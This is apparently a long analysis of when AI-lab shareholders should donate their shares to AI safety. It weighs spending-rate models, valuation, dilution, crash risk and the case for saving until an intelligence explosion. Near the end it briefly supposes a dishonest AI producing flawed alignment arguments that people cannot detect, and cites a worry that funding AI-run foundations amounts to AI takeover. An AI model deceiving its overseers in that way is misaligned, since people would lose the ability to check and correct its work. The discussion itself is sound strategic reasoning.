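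Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for simple schedules that did well on average. The best fixed rate was 4–6% a year, and the best two-step plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He warned that he had used few samples. Still, the result makes the larger numbers much less persuasive, because 4% was the baseline that the best schedules had beaten by up to 39%. A fixed rate has to work whether AGI comes soon or takes many decades, so it suits a donor who is very unsure about timelines but is much too slow for one who is confident that they are short.

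Cook also used the model to estimate how much a funder gains by adjusting its spending when its timeline changes. If a funder who is nearly certain of a 2039 median becomes convinced of a 2027 median, changing its spending to match gains it about 40%, judged by its new beliefs. Moving the other way gains about 20%. Adjusting to a shift of less than ten percentage points in the odds between the two timelines gains almost nothing, so a donor needn't rewrite the whole plan after every new forecast.

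Heavy early spending can be best even with a median AGI date of 2050, if research is a poor substitute for influence and influence quickly fades or gets more expensive, because influence can then be bought cheaply only now. Cook and Corlouer found fewer cases for saving for a late AGI while expecting an early one. This requires a very low chance of success today, a steep part of the curve that the field could reach within decades, a low discount rate, and influence that either stays affordable or matters little.

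They also built a model of people, skills and trust instead of money. The field can let these grow or use them up in a "crunch", meaning work that helps immediately but soon loses its value. With a 2030 median, the best crunch rate is 5–10% of this capacity a year, compared with at most about 3% for the later dates. These rates can be lower than the spending rates in the table because some spending, such as training a researcher, adds to capacity. A funder can therefore spend quickly while the field still saves most of its capacity.

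### Money kept for a fire alarm

One reason to keep some money is that the donor may get a clear warning. Cook and Corlouer call this a fire alarm, a point at which the funder learns when AGI will arrive and spends what it can before then. In their example, if the funder has six months' warning and spends 10% of its money in that time, the outcome is 36% better than with no alarm. If it has a year's warning and spends 20%, the outcome is 56% better.

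These figures are unreliable because, as a commenter told Cook, the comparison between spending before and after the alarm depends on the units of money. The model gives spending after the alarm a smaller exponent (0.05 instead of 0.3 for research) to represent panic and a shortage of people who can help. If research spending is $500 million a year and is measured in millions, the model gives an output of 6.5 before the alarm and 1.4 after it. If the same spending is measured in billions, the output is 0.8 before and nearly 1.0 after, so spending after the alarm looks more productive. The main table assumes no alarm, so it doesn't have this problem.

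It is also unclear whether the possibility of an alarm should make donors give faster or slower before it comes. In one test, adding an alarm made the best schedule faster, which surprised Cook and Corlouer. But in his later work with random inputs, Cook thought that leaving it out would probably have made the schedule faster. Donors who are counting on an alarm may be able to spend little of their money in time. Cook and Corlouer expected only about a tenth to be spendable, partly because wealth can be hard to turn into cash, and a donor whose shares are in a lock-up may manage even less.

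### Applying the models to lab shares

A donor with lab shares is one of many funders of AI safety. Cook thought that treating the field as one big actor worked well enough because its funders share a goal. That was easier to accept when one foundation provided two-thirds of all spending, as he and Corlouer assumed. Thousands of Anthropic employees can't coordinate in the same way, and a donor who provides only a small share of the field's funding needs a different spending rule.

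A small donor's gifts hardly change total spending, so the choice between giving and holding depends on how fast everyone else's spending grows. If it grows at a rate g, each dollar loses δ + ηg of its value in a year, and holding beats giving only if the shares return more than that. With δ at 20%, η at 1 and other people's spending growing 40% a year, the shares have to return more than 60% a year. If the donor expects less, they should give everything now, whereas under the one-fund rule they would give 20%.

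None of these models includes the arrival of large new donors. Cook and Corlouer let the field's money grow only in proportion to what it already has, and after some early experiments with a steady inflow, they doubted that it would change much. The inflow is now much larger. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from an outside estimate of $370 billion in philanthropic assets, enough for $37–100 billion of grants a year, and then works out how little of that might reach AI safety. The fastest schedule in Cook and Corlouer's table would have spent about $1.4 billion in its first year, less than 4% of the $37 billion. For someone who can give before the new money arrives, this is a strong reason to give now.

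Donors also disagree about how long their money will be useful. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied funders who support the same cause but discount the future at different rates. In the simplest cases, the impatient funders do all the early spending and leave the later spending to the patient ones, and the impatient funders gain an advantage by moving first. A donor who thinks money will lose its use by 2028 resembles an impatient funder. Holders with longer timelines could then leave the early grants to such donors, but only if those donors have shares they can sell.

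Early gifts from small donors can increase spending before AGI even when a patient large funder would have covered the same projects. When a small donor pays for such a project, the large funder keeps the money it would have spent, but *Calculating how much small donors funge with money* points out that AGI may arrive before the large funder spends those savings. If it pays out 5% of the saved money each year and AGI is five years away, it will have spent only a quarter by then, so three-quarters of the small gift adds to spending before AGI.

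The models also keep η fixed. Cook and Corlouer noted that funders in 2022 had too few people to vet grants and too few projects that could grow, but that these shortages might ease. If the field learns to use large sums well, the models' spending rates are too high because η is fixed, and AI systems that can do safety research would widen the error. But early grants may build the field's capacity to use large sums, so the argument for delay applies mainly to the bulk of a large fortune.

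Better research tools don't automatically justify waiting either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a lab should take a fixed-length pause in development to do safety research. Stronger models make the research more productive, but waiting is better only if early findings would also have lost value by the time they mattered. In the paper's main scenario, even tripling productivity doesn't change the best date. Unlike a donor's money, a delayed pause earns no interest, so this result is evidence only about V.

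Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that all money loses its value at AGI, which pushes toward fast spending. Forethought rejects this assumption in its case for saving, since it treats the period after AGI as a good time to give. If δ is 20% but money stays as useful as ever in half of the cases where AGI arrives, δ should be 10%. With a 30% return, this change lowers the one-fund share from 20% to 10% at η = 1 and from 25% to 20% at η = 2. At η = 0.5, the formula no longer gives an answer, because waiting longer always looks better.

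The assumption of a safe, steady return fits lab shares worst. Cook and Corlouer's results for different amounts of starting money show how risk can hurt a whole field. With the $4 billion they assumed, the discounted chance of success is 32%. With $6 billion it is 39%, and with $2 billion it is 22%. An even chance of $6 billion or $2 billion averages 30%, so the gamble lowers the chance of success even though average wealth stays the same. A big enough upside can make up for this. An even chance of ten times the money or a tenth of it averages 38%, but only because average wealth is then five times as large.

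The models also leave out the correlation between AI timelines and lab share prices. Suppose δ is again 20%, and the shares double in the year transformative AI arrives and rise by 12.5% in any other year. Their average return is 30%, as in the first row of the one-fund table. But if money is useless once the AI has arrived, the donor can't use the gain from that doubling, so the correct r is 12.5%. At η = 0.5, the yearly share spent rises from 10% to 27.5%. At η = 1 it stays at 20%, and at η = 2 it falls from 25% to 16%, because a poorer fund has to save more for the years when money might still be useful. So for a fund this size, the link with timelines always makes the shares less attractive to hold, but it speeds up grants only if η is below 1.

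### Newer models

Recent work hasn't replaced Cook and Corlouer's model for donors. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), for example, is about when a lab or a planner should do safety research. It counts the services customers go without as a loss from delay, so it doesn't produce a giving rate.

The newest spending model that accounts for transformative AI is much simpler. Dickens (2026), in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, wanted to know how quickly to empty his own donor-advised fund, which holds money from a tech start-up. He assumes that money is worthless after the "singularity", his term for the point when AI transforms everything, and that giving equal amounts each year until then is best. He doesn't know whether the extra time early gifts have to compound matters more than the better information available for later ones.

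If transformative AI were five years away, he would give 20% of his starting wealth each year, and if it were ten years away, 10%. If both are equally likely, he puts half the money on each plan, giving 15% a year for five years and then 5% a year for five more. With a full range of dates around a seven-year median, he would give about 20% in the first year and less each year after that. Splitting the money evenly over seven years would mean giving only 14% in the first year. The model's figure is higher because a very early date speeds up giving much more than a very late date slows it. For example, someone who thinks two years and ten years are equally likely would give 30% in each of the first two years and 5% in each of the next eight.

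This calculation is easy to use with shares that unlock in stages, since Dickens recommends redoing it before each gift. But it leaves out investment returns. A commenter, OscarD, called that a key omission and thought AI-focused funds might earn 50–100% a year. Dickens said his usual assumption of 5% after inflation would hardly change his results, but he didn't know how to include a much higher return.

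Under the one-fund rule, the effect of investment returns on how much to give depends on η. A seven-year median corresponds to a δ of about 10%. At η = 1, the fund should then give 10% a year whatever its return. At η = 2, it should give 7.5% a year if its money earns 5%, and 30% if it earns 50%. At η = 0.5, it should give 15% a year if its money earns 5%, but the formula has no answer if it earns 50%.

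## How much further could lab shares rise, and how far could they fall?

A spending plan depends on an estimate of the shares' future return, and Anthropic's recent history makes a huge return look normal. The company's valuation grew almost sixteenfold between March 2025 and May 2026, according to the funding rounds listed in *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private-company shares. The share price grew about tenfold.

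| Date | Valuation | Price per share | Valuation since March 2025 | Share price since March 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | $56.09 | ×1 | ×1 |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | $140.97 | ×3.0 | ×2.5 |
| February 2026 | $380 billion | $259.14 | ×6.2 | ×4.6 |
| May 2026 | $965 billion | $589.01 | ×15.7 | ×10.5 |
| November 2026 (listing) | about $1.5 trillion | $83 | about ×24 | about ×15 |

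The November price of $83 is for a smaller share than the prices in the older rows. Based on share counts, Anthropic seems to have split each old share into about ten before the listing, which would make $83 equal to about $830 in those rows. The last figure in the table depends on that guess.

### Why shareholders gain less than the company

A funding round adds both new money and new shares to a company. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May, and its announced valuation of $965 billion includes that money (Anthropic, 2026). The existing shares were therefore worth $900 billion. Issuing new shares didn't make the existing ones less valuable, because the company received cash in return, but $65 billion of the growth in valuation came from that cash and not from a rise in the value of existing shares.

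Existing holders do lose value when a company sells shares below the going price. In the same round, Forge lists 163 million shares at $20.93 or $50.48, while the other buyers paid $589.01. The buyers at the lower prices, presumably earlier investors with a right to buy at prices fixed long before, paid $5.5 billion for shares worth $96 billion at the round's main price. Staff options and stock units also dilute other holders. They could add about 2.85 billion shares to the 13.09 billion then expected after the listing, or 22%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026), which took the counts from the amended prospectus.

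The return multiple R is therefore the growth in the company's value divided by the growth in the number of shares. If Anthropic became ten times as valuable while its share count grew by 5% a year for five years, R would be 7.8.

Anthropic may need to issue a lot more stock. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. The listing and the share sale to business partners raised nearly $120 billion more. Revenue, borrowing or new shares will have to cover the rest.

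Reported figures for the company's total value are a poor way to track R, because some apparently include options and stock units and others don't. On 3 December, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the total at nearly $2.2 trillion with the shares around $122, while Yicai's *Anthropic涨超7% 股价创上市以来新高* (2026) put it at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $119.90. A donor who already owns shares can use the share price instead.

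### What a tenfold or hundredfold rise would take

MacAskill and Davidson consider returns of 10 to 100 times plausible for AI investments. The table below shows what such a rise in Anthropic's value would require, starting from $1.5 trillion, if investors pay 25 times yearly profit and the company keeps 30% of its revenue as profit. For comparison, world output is about $120 trillion a year.

| | Tenfold | Hundredfold |
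| --- | --- | --- |
| Company value | $15 trillion | $150 trillion |
| Yearly profit | $600 billion | $6 trillion |
| Yearly revenue | $2 trillion | $20 trillion |
| Compared with third-quarter 2026 revenue at a yearly rate | 30 times | 300 times |
| Compared with today's world output | 1.7% | 17% |

The comparison with world output is rough, because revenue includes what a company pays its suppliers. Still, a tenfold rise looks possible. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, and calls that a slowdown. If revenue kept growing by 45% a quarter, it would reach an annual rate of $2 trillion in a little over two years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that the typical customer brought in about nine times as much revenue as a year earlier. But few companies keep growing this fast once they are large,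 and the adjusted operating margin in the third quarter was 11%, well short of 30%.

At the same pace, revenue would reach the hundredfold level in under four years, and Anthropic would then be taking in the equivalent of a sixth of what the world produces today. That could only happen if AI made the world economy much larger or if Anthropic took over a huge part of it, so a donor who expects a hundredfold return is assuming transformative AI.

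Transformative AI could also make investors pay less for each dollar of profit. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models an economy that grows 30% a year after transformative AI arrives, with interest rates settling at about 35%. A standard formula values a company with steadily growing profits at its yearly profit divided by the gap between the interest rate and the profit's growth rate. If Anthropic's profits grew as fast as the economy, its shares would be worth 1 / (0.35 − 0.30), or 20 times yearly profit. If its profits grew 15% a year, which would be excellent today, the shares would be worth only 5 times yearly profit.

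In that world, a donor who had already sold their lab shares and kept the cash could also get rich by lending it at 35% a year.

### Do investors already expect transformative AI?

A lab's future growth doesn't by itself make its shares a good investment, because the price may already reflect that growth. Donors who hold lab shares because they expect high returns usually believe other investors underestimate AI.

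Suppose investors think a share has a 5% chance of rising tenfold. If they consider today's price fair, then ignoring interest, they must expect the share to average 0.53 times that price in the other 95% of cases, because 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 0.53 is about 1. A donor who puts the chance of the tenfold rise at 20% expects an average R of 2.4, so holding can be worth a lot if the donor is right about AI and the market is wrong.

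Being right about the market may still not be enough to justify holding. If V is 0.15 after the tenfold rise and 0.8 otherwise, as in the fast and slower worlds of the earlier example, a held dollar does 0.64 times as much good as a dollar given today. The donor would also need to expect V to be at least a third if the shares rise tenfold.

Economists have looked mainly at bonds for signs of what investors expect from AI. A share price can rise because investors expect more profit or because they value future money differently. A government bond pays a fixed amount, so its price is easier to interpret. In the simplest theory, people have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them, so lenders would demand higher interest rates. Uncertainty pushes rates down, because worried people save more.

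*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at the current price. Yields fell on average, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Nearly all the drop came from releases after which forecasters on the site Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

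In the simplest theory, falling yields mean investors expect slower growth, or think extinction and limitless abundance are less likely. If slower growth is the explanation, an average release lowered expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, answered with a plain "No" based on an earlier version of the results. Andrews and Farboodi's July 2026 version is closer to a yes, since news about AI moved the price of an asset that has nothing to do with AI. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss several ways good news for AI could lower yields. The gains may go to rich people who save most of them, better growth prospects may make US government debt look safer, or people who own no AI assets may expect to become poorer and save more.

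The direction of the effect also depends on which models you count. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that yields rose by roughly 0.1 percentage points around the median release of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The total effect was hard to distinguish from zero when those releases were included.

So investors do seem to react to AI news, but they don't seem to expect explosive economic growth. Long-term US yields averaged around 4.25% in 2023–24, nowhere near 35%. If most investors had expected 30% growth within a few years, they should have demanded far more interest to lend for decades. Andrews and Farboodi, however, cite a 2026 paper that points to higher expectations. In it, Wachter and Wachter infer from tech companies' AI spending and the industry's forecasts that those companies expect fast economic growth, though with great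 uncertainty. The bond study also stops in December 2025, when Anthropic was worth less than a quarter of what it is now.

Even if bond investors are underestimating AI, lab shares may not be cheap. The price of Anthropic stock is set by the people most willing to pay for it, who may be much more optimistic than the average bondholder. They may even be willing to overpay. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026) models investors who buy AI stocks as insurance against a sudden AI takeoff that leaves them poorer. (AI agents generated the paper, apart from a preface by Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board.) People accept a low average return on insurance because it pays out when they need the money. If the model is right, AI shares return less on average than their risk alone would suggest.

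That insurance suits a donor who expects grants to be unusually valuable during a takeoff. A donor who thinks grants will be too late to help by then is holding insurance they can't use, and could sell the shares to someone who wants it.

### How a lab could succeed while its shareholders don't

Competition could pass most of the benefits of AI to customers rather than shareholders. If several labs sell models that do the same job, customers can choose the cheapest, and prices fall toward the cost of running the models. A lab that cuts its prices by 90% has to sell ten times as much to keep the same revenue. Something similar happened with solar panels, which became one of the cheapest sources of electricity, but the largest Chinese manufacturers lost billions of dollars in 2024.

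Anthropic is currently in a strong position. EconoTimes reports that it brought in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, against OpenAI's $10 billion, and receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to language models. But Mowshowitz attributes its slower third quarter partly to its models having lost ground to rivals in practical use. He also reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its competitors unless it gets AI to drive AI's further development. Because Anthropic's lead can shrink within a quarter, it is a weak basis for valuing the company at 25 times profits it hasn't earned yet.

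Suppliers may also take much of the money. The $800 billion in computing commitments will go to companies that make chips and run data centers, and Anthropic owes it even if its own prices fall.

Governments could limit the profits through regulation, special taxes or nationalization. These risks are probably highest when the technology works best. A government might leave a chatbot company alone but intervene in one whose systems can replace most workers or break military codes. Chen's model supports this worry, because in it the case for transferring money from AI's winners to everyone else becomes compelling once growth is fast enough to outweigh the economic cost of the transfers. A government that nationalized a lab might compensate shareholders, but perhaps for less than the technology's full value.

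Anthropic could also choose to earn less. It is a public benefit corporation, and the prospectus requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. The co-founders hold just over half the votes on most matters, while a trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. If they slowed development for safety's sake, outside shareholders could do little about it. An AI safety donor might welcome that decision but would have less to give. Mowshowitz thinks the company wouldn't slow down on its own, so this risk may be smaller than the governance rules imply.

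Because of these possibilities, a donor can't infer a large R just from the belief that AI will be enormously important. R can be low even in the fast world. If a government takes over the labs in 2028, a donor who held shares to give during the intelligence explosion could have little money to give when it comes.

### How far the shares could fall

The shares have already had some large falls in their first few weeks of trading. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) reported that on 24 November, the fourth day of trading, they fell to 34% below their peak of $115, and nobody was sure why. Even before the listing, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion* (Nolan, 2026) noted that the proposed valuation was far below the $2 trillion some people had floated weeks earlier, because AI stocks were selling off.

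OpenAI's reduced target of $1.25 trillion has been a more lasting disappointment for its shareholders. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's latest quarterly operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts aren't fully comparable. In July 2026, semiconductor and AI hardware stocks together lost more than $1 trillion in value.

Individual stocks do badly more often than most people think. In *Do Stocks Outperform Treasury Bills?* (2018), Hendrik Bessembinder, a finance professor at Arizona State University, examined about 26,000 US stocks that traded between 1926 and 2016. More than half returned less over their lifetimes than one-month government bills, and the most common lifetime result was a total loss. The best 4% of companies accounted for all of the stock market's gain over government bills.

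Most of those 26,000 companies were small, and many survived only a few years, so their record doesn't imply that Anthropic will probably go to zero. Anthropic is already one of the rare winners, but that gain went to the investors who held it at $56.09, and a donor deciding today gets only future returns. The average return on stocks is much better than the typical one because a few companies raise the average. An index fund is sure to own those companies, whereas a donor with a single stock may not.

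Past technology crashes give a better idea of how far a leading company can fall. The Nasdaq Composite, an index full of internet companies, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took until 2015 to return to its peak. Amazon fell by more than 90% and then became one of the most valuable companies in the world. Cisco, which made the equipment the internet ran on, fell by almost as much and didn't regain its old high until December 2025. Many investors who were right that the internet would change the economy still lost most of their money, and even those who had picked Amazon waited years to recover their losses.

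Such a delay is much worse for a donor with short timelines than for someone saving for retirement. If Anthropic's shares fell by 80% in 2027 and didn't recover until 2035, the retirement saver could wait, but a donor who wanted to fund safety work in 2028 would have a fifth of the money.

Warnings of a bubble are little help in deciding when to sell. In October 2025, the Bank of England said that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. An Anthropic employee who responded by selling at the September price would have missed a fourfold rise by the following May. The warning could still prove right, because shares can rise a long way and then lose all of the gain in a crash. Donors can't predict when a crash will come, but they can decide how much of the money they need to protect from one.

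The AI safety field suddenly lost a large donor in 2022. The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the crypto exchange FTX, had quickly become one of the field's biggest funders that year, and some people had given up paid jobs to start projects with its grants. On 10 November its staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honor many of the grants it had promised, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Other funders then had far more applicants and less money, so they turned down work that they might have supported a few months earlier. FTX's creditors also had a claim to some of the money that had already been paid out. Effective Ventures, a group of charities that had received FTX donations, later agreed to return about $27 million.

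A fall in a listed company's share price could leave charities in the same position as the Future Fund's grantees, with new staff and leases and no money to pay for them. Unlike FTX's collapse, which was caused by fraud, it wouldn't let creditors reclaim old grants. A donor can avoid leaving charities short by selling enough shares to cover a promise when making it. Someone who commits $1 million a year to a research group for three years should have $3 million in something safer than lab stock.

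### When a donor should mind the risk

Suppose a share has an even chance of tripling or falling to a fifth of its value. On average, it ends up at 1.6 times its starting value. But someone who stakes everything on this bet twice and wins once is left with 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of their original money, the same as multiplying it by about 0.77 each time. This geometric average is the typical result per bet for someone who keeps staking everything, and by that measure the bet is a bad one.

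Most people should go by something closer to 0.77 with their own savings, since losing 80% of them hurts much more than tripling them helps. Charity can be different. If a thousand donors with $1 million each make separate bets at these odds, about half will win, and the field will almost certainly end up with close to $1.6 billion. Any one donor's result hardly changes that total, and a dollar does as much good whether that donor won or lost. So each donor can go by the average and take the bet, even if the typical result looks bad.

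Now suppose that all thousand own the same stock, and that nobody else funds the field. It will have either $3 billion or $200 million. If η is 1, a dollar does a third as much good as it does today in the first case, and five times as much in the second. The two choices then compare as follows:

- Holding the share is worth 0.5 × 3 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 5 = 1.0.
- Selling it and keeping the cash is worth 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 5 = 2.67.

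One small donor who sells while the others hold therefore does more than two and a half times as much good as one who also holds, despite giving up a bet with an average return of 60%. This is because the seller has cash when everyone else has run out. The real difference would be smaller, because some funders' money doesn't depend on one stock and a field can't always use more of one donor's money when others cut back. But it's a mistake for thousands of people with the same employer to treat the returns on their shares as independent.

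For someone who controls all of a field's money, the choice depends on how quickly returns diminish, which η measures. The bet is equivalent to a certain loss of 23% if η is 1, or a certain gain of 19% if η is 0.5. It breaks even when η is about 0.7, which is also the value that Cook and Corlouer's model implies for research spending. A funder who isn't sure whether η is 0.5 or 1 therefore can't be sure whether a bet like this is worth taking, even if they know the exact odds.

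Staff have another reason to sell some shares, because they could also lose their jobs and personal savings in a crash that destroyed their charitable money. They might then stop giving altogether, which would lower V as well as R.

### Would public AI stocks do as well?

A donor who sells lab shares but still expects rapid AI progress can buy shares in chipmakers, cloud companies and other labs' owners. In a 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that this might return about as much as owning a lab. Someone who invested their own money in Nvidia in January 2021, and borrowed an equal amount at 5.5% interest to buy more, would have earned about 120% a year, or roughly 40 times their money by the time of the discussion. A mix of Google, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, bought with the same amount of borrowing, would have returned about 64% a year.

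The commenter acknowledged that the example was cherry-picked. In January 2021 nobody knew that Nvidia would do so well, and a list of possible AI winners would have included many companies that did far worse. The mix of three stocks has the same problem, because the commenter chose all three after they had done well.

Investors who borrow also need luck with their timing. Nvidia's shares fell by about two-thirds between November 2021 and October 2022. An investor who had borrowed half the purchase price in January 2021 would have survived that fall, but one who did the same at the November peak would have lost everything before ChatGPT came out.

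The comparison looks worse now than it did in 2025. By Forge's figures, Anthropic's share price rose from $11.23 in May 2023 to $140.97 in September 2025, about 200% a year without any borrowing, and then quadrupled by May 2026. This comparison also relies on hindsight, since a person choosing a lab in 2023 might have picked one that has since fallen behind.

Public stocks more reliably make a donor less dependent on any one company. If labs undercut each other's prices, chipmakers may sell more than ever. If Anthropic loses its lead to Google, a donor who owns both companies loses much less than one who owns only Anthropic. Public stocks were also far easier to sell before Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic shares that have come out of the lock-up are now almost as easy to sell.

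Selling Anthropic shares to buy Nvidia mainly protects a donor against Anthropic falling behind its rivals. It offers much less protection against a fall in the whole sector. Anthropic's suppliers are counting on the $800 billion it has promised to spend, so a crisis at the lab would quickly reach them, and many other AI safety donors would be losing money at the same time. To have money left after an AI crash, a donor needs to hold some of it in bonds, cash or companies that have little to do with AI.

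## Should most of the money wait until AI is already transforming the world?

Cook and Corlouer's model assumes that money loses all its value when AGI arrives, but MacAskill thinks large donors should keep most of their money until then and spend it during the intelligence explosion. He argued this in his July 2026 conversation with Davidson, which Forethought described as informal and about early-stage research. The draft wasn't on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page in late November, when the newest article there dated from June. The figure of 5% before the end of 2029 therefore comes from Manifund's account of the draft.

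An Anthropic co-founder's pledge is worth at least about $13 billion at the listing price, and about three years remain until the end of 2029. Giving away 5% by then would mean giving roughly $210 million a year, while Manifund's 30–50% would mean giving $1.3–2.1 billion a year.

As a share of the fund, that is 1.6% a year, compared with 10–16%. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* estimated that wealthy people usually give 1–1.5% a year, compared with estimates of around 10% for the new AI money. So a donor who gave little because they kept putting it off would give at close to MacAskill's 1.6% without having considered any of his reasons.

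Both organizations depend on donations. Forethought wrote in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) that it expected to hire at least three researchers, and perhaps more depending on funding. It also raises money on Manifund through a page titled *Research on how to navigate the transition*. In its reply, Manifund suggests, half in jest, giving $100 million to its own regranting program, in which people it selects choose the grants. Manifund gains if donors accept its argument, while Forethought mostly doesn't gain if they accept MacAskill's. But MacAskill makes exceptions for small donors and for grants that help people give well later, and a research group like Forethought can seek money under both exceptions.

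### Tenfold returns and little time to spend them

MacAskill and Davidson base their case on investment returns of perhaps 10 to 100 times, which they think markets haven't priced in. The bond evidence and the optimism of AI investors make it doubtful that lab shares are that cheap. A commenter under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* objected that anyone who could earn such returns without much risk should start a rival to the trading firm Jane Street. Bets on AI can also lose money. The Situational Awareness fund, which bets on AI, fell from $45 billion to $10 billion, and The Innermost Loop's *Welcome to August 15, 2026* (2026) attributes the drop to borrowing.

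The argument for waiting is older than the boom. *If slow-takeoff AGI is somewhat likely, don't give now*, a 2019 forum post, assumed that AI would transform the economy over several years, that listed companies would lead, and that their shareholders would get a large share of the gains. Under those assumptions, a donor should invest now and give later.

One person pointed out in reply that the donor also needs time to spend the gains. Under the definition of a slow takeoff the post used, the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. A donor might come out of those four years with twice as much money but only a year or two left to spend it on AI safety. The post's author found the point confusing at first, and wrote in 2021 that they now felt confident they could use the gains well.

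Higher returns make the money harder to spend well. Suppose a donor with $1 billion gives away 5% and the rest grows tenfold, to $9.5 billion. If the useful period lasts two years, the donor has to grant about $13 million a day. A human team could hardly vet grants at that pace, so the case for waiting depends on AI doing much of the vetting and much of the funded work.

### Does money stop mattering at AGI?

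MacAskill and Davidson argue that donors shouldn't treat AGI as a deadline. Their reasoning goes back to an earlier paper. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) argues that AI able to speed up research could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. People would then face one hard decision after another, about new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, who gets the resources of space, and how to treat digital minds. If AGI starts a period like this, donors who still have money then can influence what comes next.

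Zvi Mowshowitz called this position "bonkers", in a passage that a commenter quoted under *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. He thinks that by the time the money arrives, everyone may be dead or humanity may already have lost. If things are going well, funding will be abundant and the best chances to affect the outcome will have passed. V is close to zero in all of these cases. Mowshowitz also dislikes investing in AI to give later, since it may speed up the danger. But he accepts that donors can hedge across different possible futures.

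Mowshowitz leaves out the case MacAskill cares about, in which AI is already transforming the world but the outcome is still open. Suppose the shares rise tenfold and a dollar given in that case does as much good as a dollar given today. Holding then breaks even if the case has just a 10% chance of happening. But other donors' shares will have risen too. If their giving cuts the good each dollar does to a fifth of today's level, holding breaks even only if the chance is 50%. So Mowshowitz can be right about when to give without being certain that the outcome will be settled by then.

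Even in the open case, a donor has to act fast. If a century of progress takes four years, each calendar year brings 25 years' worth. If a donor needs six months to sell shares, choose a project and send the money, the world will change in that time as much as it would in about twelve years at today's pace.

Manifund objects that humans may survive but lose their influence. MacAskill suggested that a donor could let an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people intend, run a foundation. Carol N replied that giving an AI hundreds of billions of dollars to solve alignment sounds like letting AI take over. Part of the worry is that the plan is circular, because the donor needs an AI they can trust with the money, and much of the money is meant for making AI trustworthy. Keeping humans in charge of the grants avoids this but loses the speed that the plan depends on.

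The circularity matters less for other causes. A donor who wants better protection against pandemics could use an AI that is good at biology but only moderately trustworthy, as long as people can test its results before acting on them.

### AI workers in place of people charities can't hire

A charity often can't get good work done today with money alone, because it also has to find people who can do it. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin in 2000 with billions of dollars, but SpaceX started later with far less and achieved much more. Similarly, a safety charity that receives $50 million can't hire a hundred excellent researchers by next year.

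MacAskill and Davidson expect AI workers to remove this bottleneck once they can fully replace human workers. A funder could then rent as many researchers as it could afford and choose what they worked on. The two suggest assigning them to biodefense, information security and interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. They also mention population ethics, which asks how to compare futures with different numbers of people, and social choice theory, which asks how groups should combine their members' preferences. Few people work in these last two fields, and neither requires a laboratory.

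But AI workers need computing power, and the labs control much of it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* includes a scenario in which a lab at full speed puts half its computing power into making its AI more capable, 5% into safety research and the remaining 45% into serving customers. Outside funders would have to compete with every other customer to buy from that 45%, and the lab might shrink that share if research became more profitable than sales.

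Donors may not be able to buy the best AI labor. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #181* in August 2026 that Anthropic had used an unreleased version of Claude to improve a long-standing result about the Riemann zeta function. A donor outside the lab couldn't have paid to use that model.

The same newsletter reports that John Wentworth, who works on agent foundations, a highly theoretical branch of alignment research, found that Claude had begun to speed up his work meaningfully within the previous few months. So the bottleneck is already easing in a field where one might have expected AI to help late, which makes grants more useful in 2026 as well as in 2029. Carol N concludes that funders should scale up the use of AI now, for the many tasks it can already do, while people still have some control over it.

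How far a funder can rely on AI to do research also depends on the type of research. *Three types of automated alignment work*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, separates running experiments from conceptual research and from directly making a particular AI system more aligned. People can repeat an experiment to check its result. Conceptual work, such as deciding what an AI should aim for, depends on judgement, and a mistaken or dishonest AI could produce a bad argument whose flaws human readers can't find. A donor who waits to buy conceptual research from AI is therefore trusting the AI much more than one who waits to buy experiments.

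### Bargains for quick funders

If AI makes mental work cheap, software, legal advice and research should become much cheaper because they consist mostly of such work, but land, energy and factories should not. MacAskill and Davidson expect a window of "crazy philanthropic bargains" for funders who adapt before large institutions do.

They give the patent system as an example of an institution that would stop making sense. Patents let inventors charge high prices for years, usually on the grounds that inventors need to recover the cost of research. If AI could do the research for very little, a donor might pay for a drug's development and let anyone manufacture it. For a small sum, the donor would spare patients years of high prices. Another possible bargain is paying for wider access to superintelligent medical, financial and strategic advice, if only a small elite would otherwise have it.

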